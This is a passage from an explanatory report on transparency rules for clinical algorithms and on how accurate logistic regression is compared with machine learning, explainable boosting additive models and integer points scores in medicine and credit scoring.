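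ONC had little reason to restrict the type of model. According to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, the disclosures were meant to help clinical users judge whether an algorithm was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. Most evidence of these qualities comes from tests on patients. The 31 attributes did not include the coefficients or the trees, so Epic could keep the formula of either version secret.

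Urgent warnings cannot qualify for the FDA's exemption for reviewable software, but HTI-1 required the developer to disclose the same facts about an urgent warning as about a routine score. A hospital committee could study those facts months before the first alert.

### The repeal

ONC proposed to drop the requirements less than a year after they took effect. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes the proposal, HTI-5, which would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven. The final rule removes only 14, but it ends the duties to show source attributes and to manage the risks of predictive tools. Certified software must still support those tools. The rule appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit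 office.

Cost was part of the argument. In its proposal (Federal Register, 2025), ONC relayed developers' complaint that they had to support tools using any item in a standard set of patient data, even a phone number, which hardly any tool would use. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports estimated savings of $1.55 billion, but that sum covers the whole rule, not just the source attributes. The EHR Association (2026), which represents records software companies, welcomed the final rule in general terms.

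The California Department of Justice (2026) opposed the change and answered each of ONC's four reasons for it. ONC argued that most clinical users lacked the time or training to use the attributes, that the expected benefits had not appeared, that competitors outside the certification programme did not face the same requirement, and that removing the requirement would encourage innovation. California replied that certification influences the whole market because nearly all hospitals buy certified software, and that hospitals adopt tools more readily when they trust them. It added that ONC should improve the disclosures if they were hard to use.

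A federal rule against discrimination requires health care providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, sex, age or disability as inputs. California also pointed out that a hospital that can't look this up in the source attributes has to ask the vendor, who may refuse to answer.

### Whether anyone read the disclosures

In the proposal, ONC wrote that there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. This is weaker evidence of disuse than it sounds, because the requirement had applied for less than a year and developers did not have to publish how often people looked at the attributes.

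In 2022 California's attorney general began asking hospitals how they dealt with bias in commercial decision tools. Many had relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was fair, and hospitals generally knew little about how vendors had built their models, because important details were behind "proprietary walls". These answers show that hospitals lacked information before HTI-1, but they don't show whether hospitals used it once they had it.

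The same is true of a survey that California cites. In March 2025, the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, collected more than 150 responses from its members, and about 90% rated transparency as important. People who join such a coalition probably care more about the subject than most, and they can rate transparency as important without being willing to read 31 entries about a sepsis score.

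ONC and its critics may also have had different readers in mind. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and that some commenters saw the hospital's purchasing, safety and governance teams as the real audience. These teams might read the attributes only once, before buying a tool, so the software would record little use even if the attributes changed the decision. Neither side seems to have measured how often this happened.

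Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large university hospital can insist on it and can also test the tool on its own patients, as Michigan did. A small hospital has less influence over a company like Epic and may have nobody who can run such a test. It has this problem even if the model is a logistic regression, as does a small bank that buys a credit model.

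## How much accuracy regression gives up

Epic's boosted sepsis model predicted better than the regression it replaced, but Epic changed several other things at the same time. Researchers have to give both methods the same inputs and test them on the same people to measure how much accuracy regression gives up. If the loss is usually small, regression could have remained in use even without transparency rules.

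### Comparisons on patient data

*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) examined 71 clinical studies that had tried both logistic regression and machine learning. The studies dated from January 2016 to August 2017, and most were small, with medians of 1,250 patients and 19 candidate inputs.

The studies provided 282 comparisons of AUCs. The reviewers rated a comparison as having a low risk of bias only if it passed five checks. The researchers had to have tested the models soundly and treated both methods alike in which inputs they considered, whether they pre-selected inputs from the data, how they handled continuous measurements such as age, and whether they adjusted for rare outcomes.

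Because an AUC cannot exceed 1, the reviewers compared the log-odds of the AUCs. The last column converts the average differences back to the AUC scale, assuming the regression has an AUC of 0.75.

| Comparisons | Number | Average advantage of machine learning in log-odds (95% interval) | Equivalent AUC if regression has 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.75 (0.71 to 0.78) |
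| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.81 (0.79 to 0.83) |
| All | 282 | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.38) | 0.79 (0.77 to 0.81) |

On average, machine learning outperformed regression only in the comparisons that were unfair or unclear. The most common problem was in how researchers tested the models. For example, researchers who try many settings for a flexible model and keep the one that does best on the test patients will overstate how well it would do on new patients.

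However, the review's title is stronger than its evidence. The interval for the fairer comparisons runs from a loss of about 3.5 AUC points to a gain of about 3.2 (a point is 0.01), so a modest average gain remains possible. Small studies are especially likely to miss one. *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery* compares methods on 78 patients after surgery for bleeding around the brain. Regression had an AUC of 0.881 and gradient boosting 0.885, but the researchers calculate that the study could reliably detect only differences of about 3.1 points or more.

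Much of the machine learning in the review also relied on older methods. Thirty of the 71 studies used single decision trees, which did worse than the other methods, and 22 of the 26 studies with neural networks used only one hidden layer. The reviewers counted penalised regression, the method behind Epic's first sepsis model, as regression, although some researchers class it as machine learning.

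Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, object that the review by Christodoulou and colleagues compared only AUCs. Comparing calibration as well would have been difficult, because 56 of the 71 studies did not address it. They add that the review did not examine whether sample size, the number of inputs or tuning explained the differences between studies, a limitation that Christodoulou and colleagues acknowledge. Hu and colleagues conclude that better data would usually improve a clinical model more than a more complex method would.

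Newer clinical results are mixed, but most show small gaps. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Donor Kidney Discard* (2026) reports that a single logistic regression ranked donor kidneys about as well as a combination of four models. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reviews models that predict which stroke patients will recover poorly even after doctors reopen the blocked artery. The mean AUC was 0.83 for the regressions (range 0.78 to 0.87) and 0.81 for the machine-learning models (range 0.65 to 0.98).

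*Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* found a larger advantage for machine learning in predicting leaks after stomach cancer surgery, with a pooled AUC of 0.846 against 0.775. But only two of the six studies used machine learning, and the difference could be due to chance.

Very high AUCs can be a warning sign. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026) reports that regressions predicting whether fertility treatment will lead to a birth reach AUCs of 0.62 to 0.73. The reviewers regard a machine-learning model at 0.75 as a slight improvement, but they think one at 0.97 must be predicting something easier than a live birth or using information it should not have.

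### Comparisons on borrowers

Credit researchers have found more consistent gains. *Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring* (Lessmann, Seow and colleagues, 2015) compared 41 methods. An earlier version gives the AUC for each of seven datasets. The table compares regression with random forest and a single decision tree.

| Dataset | Cases | Logistic regression | Random forest | Single tree |
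|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 690 | 0.931 | 0.931 | 0.856 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.784 | 0.789 | 0.706 |
| Benelux lender 1 | 3,123 | 0.773 | 0.794 | 0.706 |
| Benelux lender 2 | 7,190 | 0.791 | 0.805 | 0.713 |
| UK lender | 30,000 | 0.720 | 0.742 | 0.684 |
| PAKDD 2010 contest | 50,000 | 0.626 | 0.643 | 0.565 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 0.693 | 0.864 | 0.797 |

The median gap between regression and random forest is 1.7 points. The last dataset has a gap of 17 points, but this is probably weak evidence about scorecards. The researchers converted categories such as occupation to weights of evidence but left numbers such as utilisation as they were. A few extreme values can badly distort a regression on raw numbers, whereas a tree uses only the order of the values. This would explain why even a single tree beat regression on this dataset, although it lost on the other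 six. A lender's analysts would have put the numbers into bins, which removes the distortion.

In the final version of the study, which used eight datasets, regression was significantly less accurate than the best methods. Random forest lowered the estimated cost of wrong decisions by an average of 5.7% compared with regression. The most accurate method, a selected combination of many models, lowered it by 4.8%, so the most accurate model is not always the most profitable.

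A lender's own data can show a larger gap than the typical benchmark. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. A penalised logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network 0.792. The neural network was also less fair, with a disadvantaged group receiving favourable decisions at 58% of the comparison group's rate, against 67% with regression. A model adjusted for fairness raised this figure to 84% with an AUC of 0.765, so it was both fairer and more accurate than the unadjusted regression. These results come from one lender, but Alonso and Carbó's study of a large Spanish bank, described earlier, also found machine learning more accurate.

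### Why public credit data may mislead

Most researchers cannot get a bank's records and use public datasets instead. Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) report in *PaMIR*, a benchmark from the company zypl.ai, that credit papers published from 2016 to 2020 used fewer than three datasets on average, and that a few small ones such as German credit dominate the field. German credit contains only 300 defaults, too few to show what a flexible model could learn from a large bank's records.

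Other public datasets include information that lenders recorded after the outcome, such as the amount recovered from a borrower who had defaulted. A model that uses this information will appear far more accurate than any model a lender could use when someone applies for credit. Such leaked information can exaggerate the advantage of flexible models if they exploit it better than regression does, whereas small datasets tend to hide that advantage.

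A less obvious error is to train a model on outcomes that were not yet known at the time it is meant to predict from. One benchmark trains models on loans that the online platform LendingClub issued before 2016 and tests them on loans from 2016, but at the start of 2016 nobody knew whether people who had borrowed a month earlier would repay. *PaMIR* instead scores each new application with a model trained only on outcomes known when the application was made. Liashkov and colleagues rebuilt 19 public datasets for such tests, covering 1.24 million loans, firms and card accounts.

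### Why the gap is often small

Flexible methods need many examples of the outcome because they estimate curves and interactions from the data, whereas a regression leaves these out unless an analyst specifies them. In a 2014 simulation by Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg, cited by Christodoulou and colleagues, logistic regression needed about 20 to 50 events (patients with the outcome) per input before its AUC became stable. Random forests and neural networks were still unstable with more than 200 events per input. In a later study cited by Hu and colleagues, random forest needed more than 20 times as many events per input as regression.

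The median study in the 2019 review had only eight events per input. With 19 inputs and an outcome that affects 18% of patients, a study would need about 2,100 patients to have 20 events per input and about 42,000 to have 400. Most hospitals could not supply 42,000 patients for a single operation or disease, but a large card issuer gets that many applicants in weeks.

Experts often build into the inputs patterns that a flexible model would otherwise have to find. For example, card utilisation is balance divided by limit, which no weighted sum of the two can reproduce, but once an analyst supplies the ratio, a regression can use it as easily as a boosted model can. Dividing a variable into bins also lets a scorecard follow a curve. In medicine, the usual inputs are a few measurements that doctors already know to be important, and Hu and colleagues note that the effects of these measurements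 are often close to linear.

Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, made a more general argument. Simple models capture the largest patterns first, so complex ones can improve only on what remains. Hand illustrates these diminishing returns with inputs that overlap. Suppose each input has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and with every other input. The share of the outcome's variation that d inputs explain together is then

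0.25d / (1 + 0.5(d − 1)).

One input explains 25% of the variance in the outcome, two explain 33% and ten explain 45%. Adding more inputs never raises the share above 50%, because each new input mostly repeats information already in the others.

Hand then compared linear discriminant analysis, an older relative of logistic regression, with the best published method on each of ten datasets. The linear method achieved between 85% and 100% of the best method's reduction in errors, relative to a baseline that puts every case in the largest class.

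On this argument, the remaining differences are small enough for practical problems to erase them. One problem is that lenders often define default as being three months behind with payments, when they could equally have chosen four. Records also contain mistakes. If 1% of defaulters and 1% of non-defaulters are mislabelled, a group with a true default risk of 2% appears to have a risk of 3.0%, and a group with a true risk of 20% appears to have 20.6%. The second group is ten times as risky as the first but looks only about seven times as risky, which leaves a weaker pattern for a model to find. Lenders also never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

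Populations also change. Using two-year loans that a British bank made from 1993 to 1997, Hand built a decision tree and a linear rule on 2,500 early customers, then used both to classify later ones. At first the tree's errors were less costly, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. The bank could not have used either model until about then, because it had to wait two years to learn which early borrowers had repaid.

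### The replies to Hand

The statistician Jerome Friedman, who had developed gradient boosting, accepted many of these points but not the conclusion. In *Comment* (2006), he pointed out that the linear method made at least 45% more errors than the best method on more than half of Hand's datasets, and nearly six times as many on one of them. If one program that reads postcodes makes twice as many errors as another, the post office has to handle twice as many misdirected letters, however much better than guessing both programs are.

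Friedman also objected to judging models by error counts, which depend only on which side of a threshold each prediction falls. A lender that sets interest rates or capital needs accurate probabilities, and a flexible model may improve these without changing many yes-or-no decisions. Analysts can restrict how closely a flexible model fits its training data, and Friedman saw no reason to assume that an older method would hold up better than such a model when the population changes.

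In *Rejoinder*, Hand agreed that there had been substantial advances but doubted that they were as large in practice as people often claimed. Hand added that postcodes are a fairly stable problem. Holte's *Elaboration on Two Points* (2006) gave further evidence for simple rules, but it also gave an exception to Hand's argument by describing a way to compare models without knowing how serious each kind of error will be or how common the outcome will be.

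The later credit results support Friedman on ranking, since random forest had a higher AUC than regression on six of the seven datasets above. Hand's evidence on changing populations comes from one bank, a single tree and 2,500 training cases. It shows that an advantage can disappear before a lender can use it, but not that a carefully restricted boosted model trained on several hundred thousand loans would also lose its advantage. A lender can find out by testing both methods on loans made after the training period, taking into account the delay in outcomes.

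### Models that arrive already trained

Pretrained table models, a newer type of model, may need much less local data. Their developers train a neural network on vast numbers of tables, many of them artificial. To score an applicant, a lender gives the trained network the applicant's details and a table of past borrowers with known outcomes, and the network returns a probability. The lender does not estimate coefficients or grow trees, and usually does not adjust any settings.

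*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. Two pretrained models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results. Their advantage was largest where data were scarce or defaults rare, conditions in which flexible methods have traditionally struggled. A shortage of data may therefore become a weaker reason to keep regression. However, Liashkov and colleagues excluded three of these datasets from *PaMIR* after checking for leaked information.

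Results on medical data are less favourable. TabPFN-3 can use up to a million training rows (*A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data*, 2026), but it does not always do better on large datasets. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat a standard form of gradient boosting on a small diabetes dataset (0.842 against 0.828) but lost on two large intensive care databases (0.792 against 0.819, and 0.759 against 0.792).

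A doctor needs reliable probabilities as well as good ranking. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) compares three pretrained models with several kinds of regression on simulated patients. The researchers know each simulated patient's true risk, so they can check the predicted probabilities directly. As the title indicates, they do not regard pretraining as an easy way to make those probabilities reliable.

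These models are also harder to interpret than boosted trees. A score depends on the network's internal weights and on every past borrower in the table, so a validator has no lender-specific formula or trees to examine. Baesens and colleagues argue that banks could still simplify validation by using the same pretrained model for many tasks.

### Better algorithms or more data

In all the comparisons so far, both methods used the same table of data. A neural network can also use information that does not fit into a scorecard, such as the text of an application or years of individual card payments. Baesens and colleagues conclude from earlier research that deep neural networks have done well with text, links between borrowers and inputs that change over time. Gradient boosting had remained the usual choice for high accuracy on ordinary tables.

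A large gain in accuracy from account data may come from the data rather than the algorithm. Kvamme and colleagues reported in 2018 that a neural network could predict mortgage defaults at a Norwegian bank with an AUC of 0.918 from account balances and transactions alone. Account histories are therefore informative, but a regression might capture much of the same information if analysts gave it summaries such as the average balance and the number of days overdrawn.

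Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of the model from the effect of the data in a 2018 study of hospital deaths. At one hospital, neural networks that used patients' complete electronic records had an AUC of 0.95 for predictions made a day after admission, compared with 0.85 for a conventional regression with 28 inputs. A regression that used a large set of inputs from the complete records reached about 0.93. On these figures, roughly 0.08 of the 0.10 difference came from the additional data and 0.02 from the neural networks.

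A more complex model is sometimes no more accurate than regression. *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models on about 63,000 older patients in Britain. One was a neural network designed to use the order and timing of events in health records. A penalised logistic regression ranked patients best, with an AUC of 0.733, and had the best calibration slope.

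The distinction also matters legally, because some rules restrict data rather than methods. Section 37a bars German credit bureaus from using account payments, so a bureau there cannot gain the benefit of account histories by replacing its regression with a neural network. A bureau allowed to use those histories could include summaries of them in a scorecard.

### What two AUC points are worth

Suppose a flexible model raises the AUC from 0.75 to 0.77, slightly more than the median gain in the credit table. A lender receives a million applications a year and approves the 800,000 with the lowest predicted risk. If it approved everyone, 5% would default. A clinic uses models with the same two AUCs to choose 200 of its 1,000 patients for a preventive drug. Without the drug, 5% of the 1,000 would have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. The calculation assumes that the scores of people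 with and without the outcome follow bell curves of equal width.

| | AUC 0.75 | AUC 0.77 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulters among the lender's 800,000 approved applicants | 23,990 | 22,320 | 1,670 fewer |
| Default rate among approved applicants | 3.00% | 2.79% | 0.21 points lower |
| Future heart attacks and strokes among the clinic's 200 chosen patients | 26.0 | 27.7 | 1.7 more |

The lender replaces about 1,670 borrowers who would default with the same number who would repay. This is a net figure, and many more applicants would get a different decision. If each default costs €4,500, or 45% of a €10,000 loan, the lender avoids losses of about €7.5 million a year and also earns interest from the additional borrowers who repay. A lender with 10,000 applications a year would avoid about 17 defaults and save roughly €75,000 a year, which might not pay for the specialist who maintains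 the model.

The clinic gains much less. If the drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks and strokes, treating 1.7 more of the patients who would otherwise have one prevents about 0.4 events in ten years, too few for the clinic to detect in its own records. A national health service with ten million similar patients would prevent about 4,200 events, so the same two points could matter to the people who write its guidelines.

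Calibration can matter more than a two-point difference in AUC, as it did for the two British heart risk models described at the start. A clinic may therefore benefit more from recalibrating its existing regression than from replacing it.

The small accuracy gains from more complex models are a good explanation for why clinics and small lenders still use regression, but a weaker one for a large bank, which could lose millions of euros a year by giving up two points. Such a bank has a reason to keep its scorecard only if the gain on its own applicants is smaller, or if validating a replacement and getting it approved would cost more than the gain is worth.

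## The pneumonia study and additive models with learned curves

A hospital that wants a flexible model's accuracy usually has to accept a model its doctors cannot read. In the mid-1990s, a group of American researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that patients at low risk could recover at home. A neural network ranked patients by risk most accurately, but the researchers preferred logistic regression because a set of readable rules learned from the same patients had linked asthma to a lower risk of death.

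### The asthma rule

The researchers had records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals with pneumonia in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of these patients died. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes a program that searched such records for simple rules. One rule classified patients under 23 as low risk if their blood oxygen was above a certain level. The asthma rule comes from a later account, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Rich Caruana had worked on the original project.

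The rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Suppose 20% of these patients would die at home but only 5% in intensive care. The records contain only the 5%, so a model that recommends home treatment for everyone with a predicted risk below 6% would send these patients home, where their risk is 20%. Ambrosino and colleagues had noticed the general problem. All their patients were in hospital, so using any model built on the data meant assuming that people who did well there would do as well at home.

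The neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs. But Caruana and colleagues explain that the researchers worried the network might contain other dangerous patterns that nobody knew to look for. If pregnant women also received unusually intensive care, the network might recommend sending them home too. The regression had also learned that asthma was protective, but the researchers could see the negative coefficient and change it.

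The researchers and doctors who would decide whether to test this model on patients had to understand it. Caruana and colleagues give safety as their reason and mention no legal requirement. Simplicity also had a practical purpose, since according to Ambrosino and colleagues the ideal model would use a few key findings and let a doctor do the calculation on paper.

The researchers probably gave up less accuracy than the story suggests. Caruana and colleagues report that on one dataset the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and regression only 0.77. These figures match results the project later published in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). That study had only 2,287 patients and predicted severe complications and emergency intensive care as well as death. Its regression had an AUC of 0.828 when trained on 1,200 patients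 but 0.774 when trained on 1,601, perhaps because of how the software selected inputs. The network had an AUC of 0.866 when trained on 1,200 patients, so more than half of the 0.09 gap comes from one poor regression.

Caruana and colleagues put the network's advantage on the 14,199 patients at about two points. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) had compared eight methods on the same patients by a measure closer to the actual decision. The measure was how many of the patients each model predicted to survive had died. All eight error rates were within one percentage point of each other, and none differed significantly from that of regression.

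In 1997, Michael Fine, a physician on the project, and colleagues published the Pneumonia Severity Index, a points table for doctors that they developed using the same 14,199 patients. Its 20 inputs do not include asthma.

### One curve for each input

By 2015 Caruana and others had a model that was about as accurate as the neural network and that doctors could still inspect. An additive model keeps the sum in a logistic regression but replaces each straight line with a curve:

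log-odds = b₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here b₀ is a constant, fᵢ is the curve for input xᵢ, and fᵢⱼ is a surface for the pair of inputs xᵢ and xⱼ. The model includes surfaces for only a few selected pairs. If every fᵢ is a straight line and there are no pairs, the formula is an ordinary logistic regression. A scorecard with bins is also a special case, in which each curve is a series of steps. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) treats points scores as a kind of linear model, and linear models as a kind of additive model.

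Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced these models in the 1980s and fitted them with smooth curves. A newer version, the explainable boosting machine, builds each curve from small decision trees. *InterpretML* (2019) describes free software for it.

Training works like ordinary gradient boosting, except that each tree uses only one input and the algorithm cycles through the inputs. Suppose half the patients are under 70, and 5% of them die, compared with 15% of the older half. The algorithm starts by predicting a 10% risk for everyone, or log-odds of −2.20. It then grows a small tree on age, which splits the patients at 70. The prediction is five percentage points too high for the younger group and five too low for the older one. A common update rule converts these errors into changes of −0.56 and +0.56 in the log-odds. The algorithm applies only a small fraction of each change,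 say a hundredth, so the age curve is now −0.0056 for patients under 70 and +0.0056 for those 70 or over.

Next the algorithm moves to another input, such as breathing rate, and fits a tree to the remaining errors. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) calls this cyclic boosting, because the algorithm returns to the first input after the last. If only age mattered, the age curve would settle after several hundred cycles at about −0.6 for the younger group and +0.6 for the older one. The steps are so small that the order of the inputs hardly matters.

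The trees for age use no other input, so they add up to a single curve, which the software can store as a table. To score a patient, it looks up one number for each input and adds them. Developers usually repeat the training on many random samples of patients and average the results. The spread of the curves across samples gives a rough error band around each averaged curve.

The algorithm adds pairs of inputs last. It ranks all possible pairs by how much of the remaining error they would explain and keeps the best. Caruana and colleagues kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs in the pneumonia data. A doctor can view each pair as a coloured map with one input along each axis.

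### What the 2015 study found

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 pneumonia patients and kept the original split of 9,847 for training and 4,352 for testing. They also tried to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of going home, using a dataset with 3,956 inputs and nearly 300,000 patients.

| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
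| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive model with pairs beat regression by 1.4 points on the first problem and 3.1 on the second, and it did at least as well as the models that doctors cannot read. Much of the gain on pneumonia seems to come from finer curves. For the regression, medical experts had cut each measurement into ranges, such as ages 40 to 54 and 55 to 63. When the researchers gave the additive model the same ranges instead of the exact values, its score fell by about one point.

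Results on other datasets are similar, with exceptions. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared additive models with other methods on ten datasets, six of them medical. Explainable boosting machines without pairs had an average AUC of 0.866, the same as boosted trees, against 0.853 for regression. But on one set of 24,508 intensive care patients, a random forest reached 0.860, the additive model 0.834 and regression 0.793, so the restriction to one curve per input noticeably reduced performance there. On the smallest dataset, with 457 heart patients, regression did better than either kind of flexible model, which fits the earlier evidence that flexible methods need many cases.

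The curves in the pneumonia model showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, like asthma, appeared to lower the risk of death, probably because these patients also received earlier or more intensive care. No one on the original project had noticed either pattern. The curve for heart rate made no medical sense until the researchers found that the database recorded a zero for the 91% of patients whose heart rate was normal or missing.

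The age curve was flat up to about 50 and then rose, slowly at first. It was −0.27 for young adults and +0.35 at 86, so an 86-year-old's odds of dying were 1.9 times those of a 40-year-old with the same other findings. The curve also had small jumps at 67 and 86 and a drop after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might reflect retirement or a change of health insurance, and that the drop is probably due to chance because there were so few patients over 95. A regression with a straight line for age would have hidden these features, and a boosted model might contain the same jumps unnoticed.

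The larger model was harder to read because it had 4,456 curves and surfaces, too many for a doctor to check. The researchers instead ranked the inputs that contributed most to risk for each of three patients, one of whom had been an inpatient 19 times in the past year. A ranking like this explains a single score well, but a doctor who relies on it could still miss a rule like the asthma one among the model's thousands of other curves.

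### Editing a curve

An expert can correct an additive model without retraining it. For asthma, Caruana and colleagues suggest either setting the curve to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so removing one leaves their average score unchanged.

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built a program called GAM Changer that lets doctors edit a model's curves on a screen. They used it on the pneumonia model and on a model of sepsis in 26,564 children. In the sepsis model, the predicted risk dipped slightly for temperatures between 39.4°C and 40°C, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether a drug would bring the fever down. The physician on the team flattened the dip so that a child with a high fever would not look safer than one with a slightly lower fever. The predicted risk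 also fell at very low blood pressure, but only 19 of the 5,000 children in the sample had readings in the lowest range, and most of those readings were probably errors. The physician raised the risk there, preferring false alarms to missed cases.

Editing can make a model less accurate. The team removed the drop in the pneumonia curve after age 100. The edit affected 28 of 5,000 patients and led to two more errors, lowering overall accuracy by 0.0004, but the people affected were disproportionately women, who live longer. The program displays such side effects, records each edit and lets users undo it. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026), which also uses additive models, accepts that a model may become less accurate after an expert prunes it.

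However, accuracy on old records can't show whether the asthma edit was right. Patients with asthma died less often in those records, so a model that ignores asthma should predict deaths in them slightly less accurately, whether or not the edit was safe. Wang and colleagues set the effect of asthma to zero but acknowledged that one could argue for a higher risk. To find the right value, doctors would need evidence about similar patients who did not go to intensive care.

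Users could also abuse the freedom to edit. One of seven data scientists who tried the program warned that anyone could add whatever relationship they wanted. Wang and colleagues concede that their safeguards cannot stop biased or malicious edits, and they call for guidelines on when and how to edit.

### Different curves, equal accuracy

Critics of additive models argue that a curve can be easy to read and still mislead. Suppose two inputs are exact copies and together add 0.6 to the log-odds for older patients. One model could give the first input 0.6 and the second nothing. Another could give each 0.3, and a third could give the first 1.6 and the second −1.0. All three make identical predictions, but a doctor who looked at the third would think the second input protected patients.

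Real inputs are seldom exact copies of each other, but many overlap. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) calls this problem concurvity, meaning that curves of some inputs can reproduce a curve of another. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, illustrate it with simulated data in which three inputs directly affected the outcome. A model using those three had a typical error of 0.528. Replacing one of them with an input that had no direct effect raised the error only to 0.539, so anyone who saw only the second model would have credited the wrong input.

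Medical data show the same ambiguity. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) reports 100 different sets of curves for intensive care patients that all fitted the data nearly as well as the best set. Many had the same general shape, but some differed noticeably.

The choice of algorithm also affects which inputs appear to matter. Chang and colleagues fitted several additive models to records of 6,172 defendants in Florida to predict who would reoffend. Two of the models had similar AUCs, 0.745 and 0.743, but race had no visible effect in the first and a strong effect in the second. The algorithm used for the first model added the most informative input at each step, so stronger inputs correlated with race could absorb the effect of race. An explanation that omits race may therefore come from a model that still treats racial groups differently.

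Tree-based models can also produce jumps in a curve where the true risk is smooth. In the records of intensive care patients, Chang and colleagues saw predicted risk dip at blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. They attribute the dips to doctors treating patients more aggressively above these round numbers. But when they simulated outcomes from a smooth curve, the tree-based models still produced a jump at 225. A doctor could not tell from the shape of the curve whether a dip was real.

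Supporters can answer part of this criticism. Ordinary regression has the same problem with overlapping inputs, although more flexible curves make it worse, as Zhang and colleagues point out. A post-hoc explanation of a boosted model also adds uncertainty of its own. Chang and colleagues still recommend tree-based additive models. Because the usual explainable boosting machine updates the curve for each input in turn, it spreads the credit among related inputs and is less likely to hide one of them. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* proposes penalising curves that are correlated with each other. Zhang and colleagues found in a test that the curves remained related in ways that such a penalty does not detect. They suggest showing experts several good models instead of one.

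How much the objection matters depends on what the reader wants to know. The curves show exactly how the chosen model calculates a score, even though the developer could have chosen other, equally good models. A reader can use them to learn why a patient received a high score, but not to predict what would happen if the patient's blood pressure changed. Caruana and colleagues warn against interpreting the curves as causal, and note that adding or removing an input would change the other curves.

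Editing falls between these two uses. A doctor who deletes the asthma curve knows exactly how the scores will change. But patients with asthma often wheeze or have other lung disease, so the curves for those conditions may still reflect some of the benefit of intensive care. The doctor has to check those curves too, and the overlap makes it hard to tell how much of each to remove.

### Points chosen by a search

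A second line of research keeps the points table but changes how developers choose the points. Traditionally, they fit a logistic regression, divide the coefficients by a convenient number and round. Rounding can discard useful information. For example, if two findings each have a coefficient of 0.45 and one point represents 1.0, both round to zero, although the odds of the outcome are about 2.5 times higher for a patient with both findings than for a patient with neither.

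Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin developed a method that searches directly for the best whole-number points. It minimises the usual measure of error for a logistic regression plus a penalty for every input in the table, allowing only whole numbers within a set range, such as −5 to 5. With that range and ten inputs, there are about 26 billion possible tables. The algorithm avoids testing them all by ruling out groups of tables that cannot beat the best one found so far. If it runs to the end, it proves that no better table exists under the chosen limits.

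Doctors have used the method for seizures. Many seriously ill patients have seizures without visible convulsions, which only a recording of brain activity (an EEG) can detect. Long recordings need equipment and specialists, so hospitals want to know who needs one. In 2017 Aaron Struck and colleagues, including Ustun and Rudin, published 2HELPS2B, a score based on 5,427 recordings. Its name is a reminder of its six items:

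| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief bursts of rhythmic activity | 2 |
| Repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or independently on both | 1 |
| Any repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| Extra features on top of a repeating pattern, such as fast activity | 1 |
| Isolated spikes typical of epilepsy | 1 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 |

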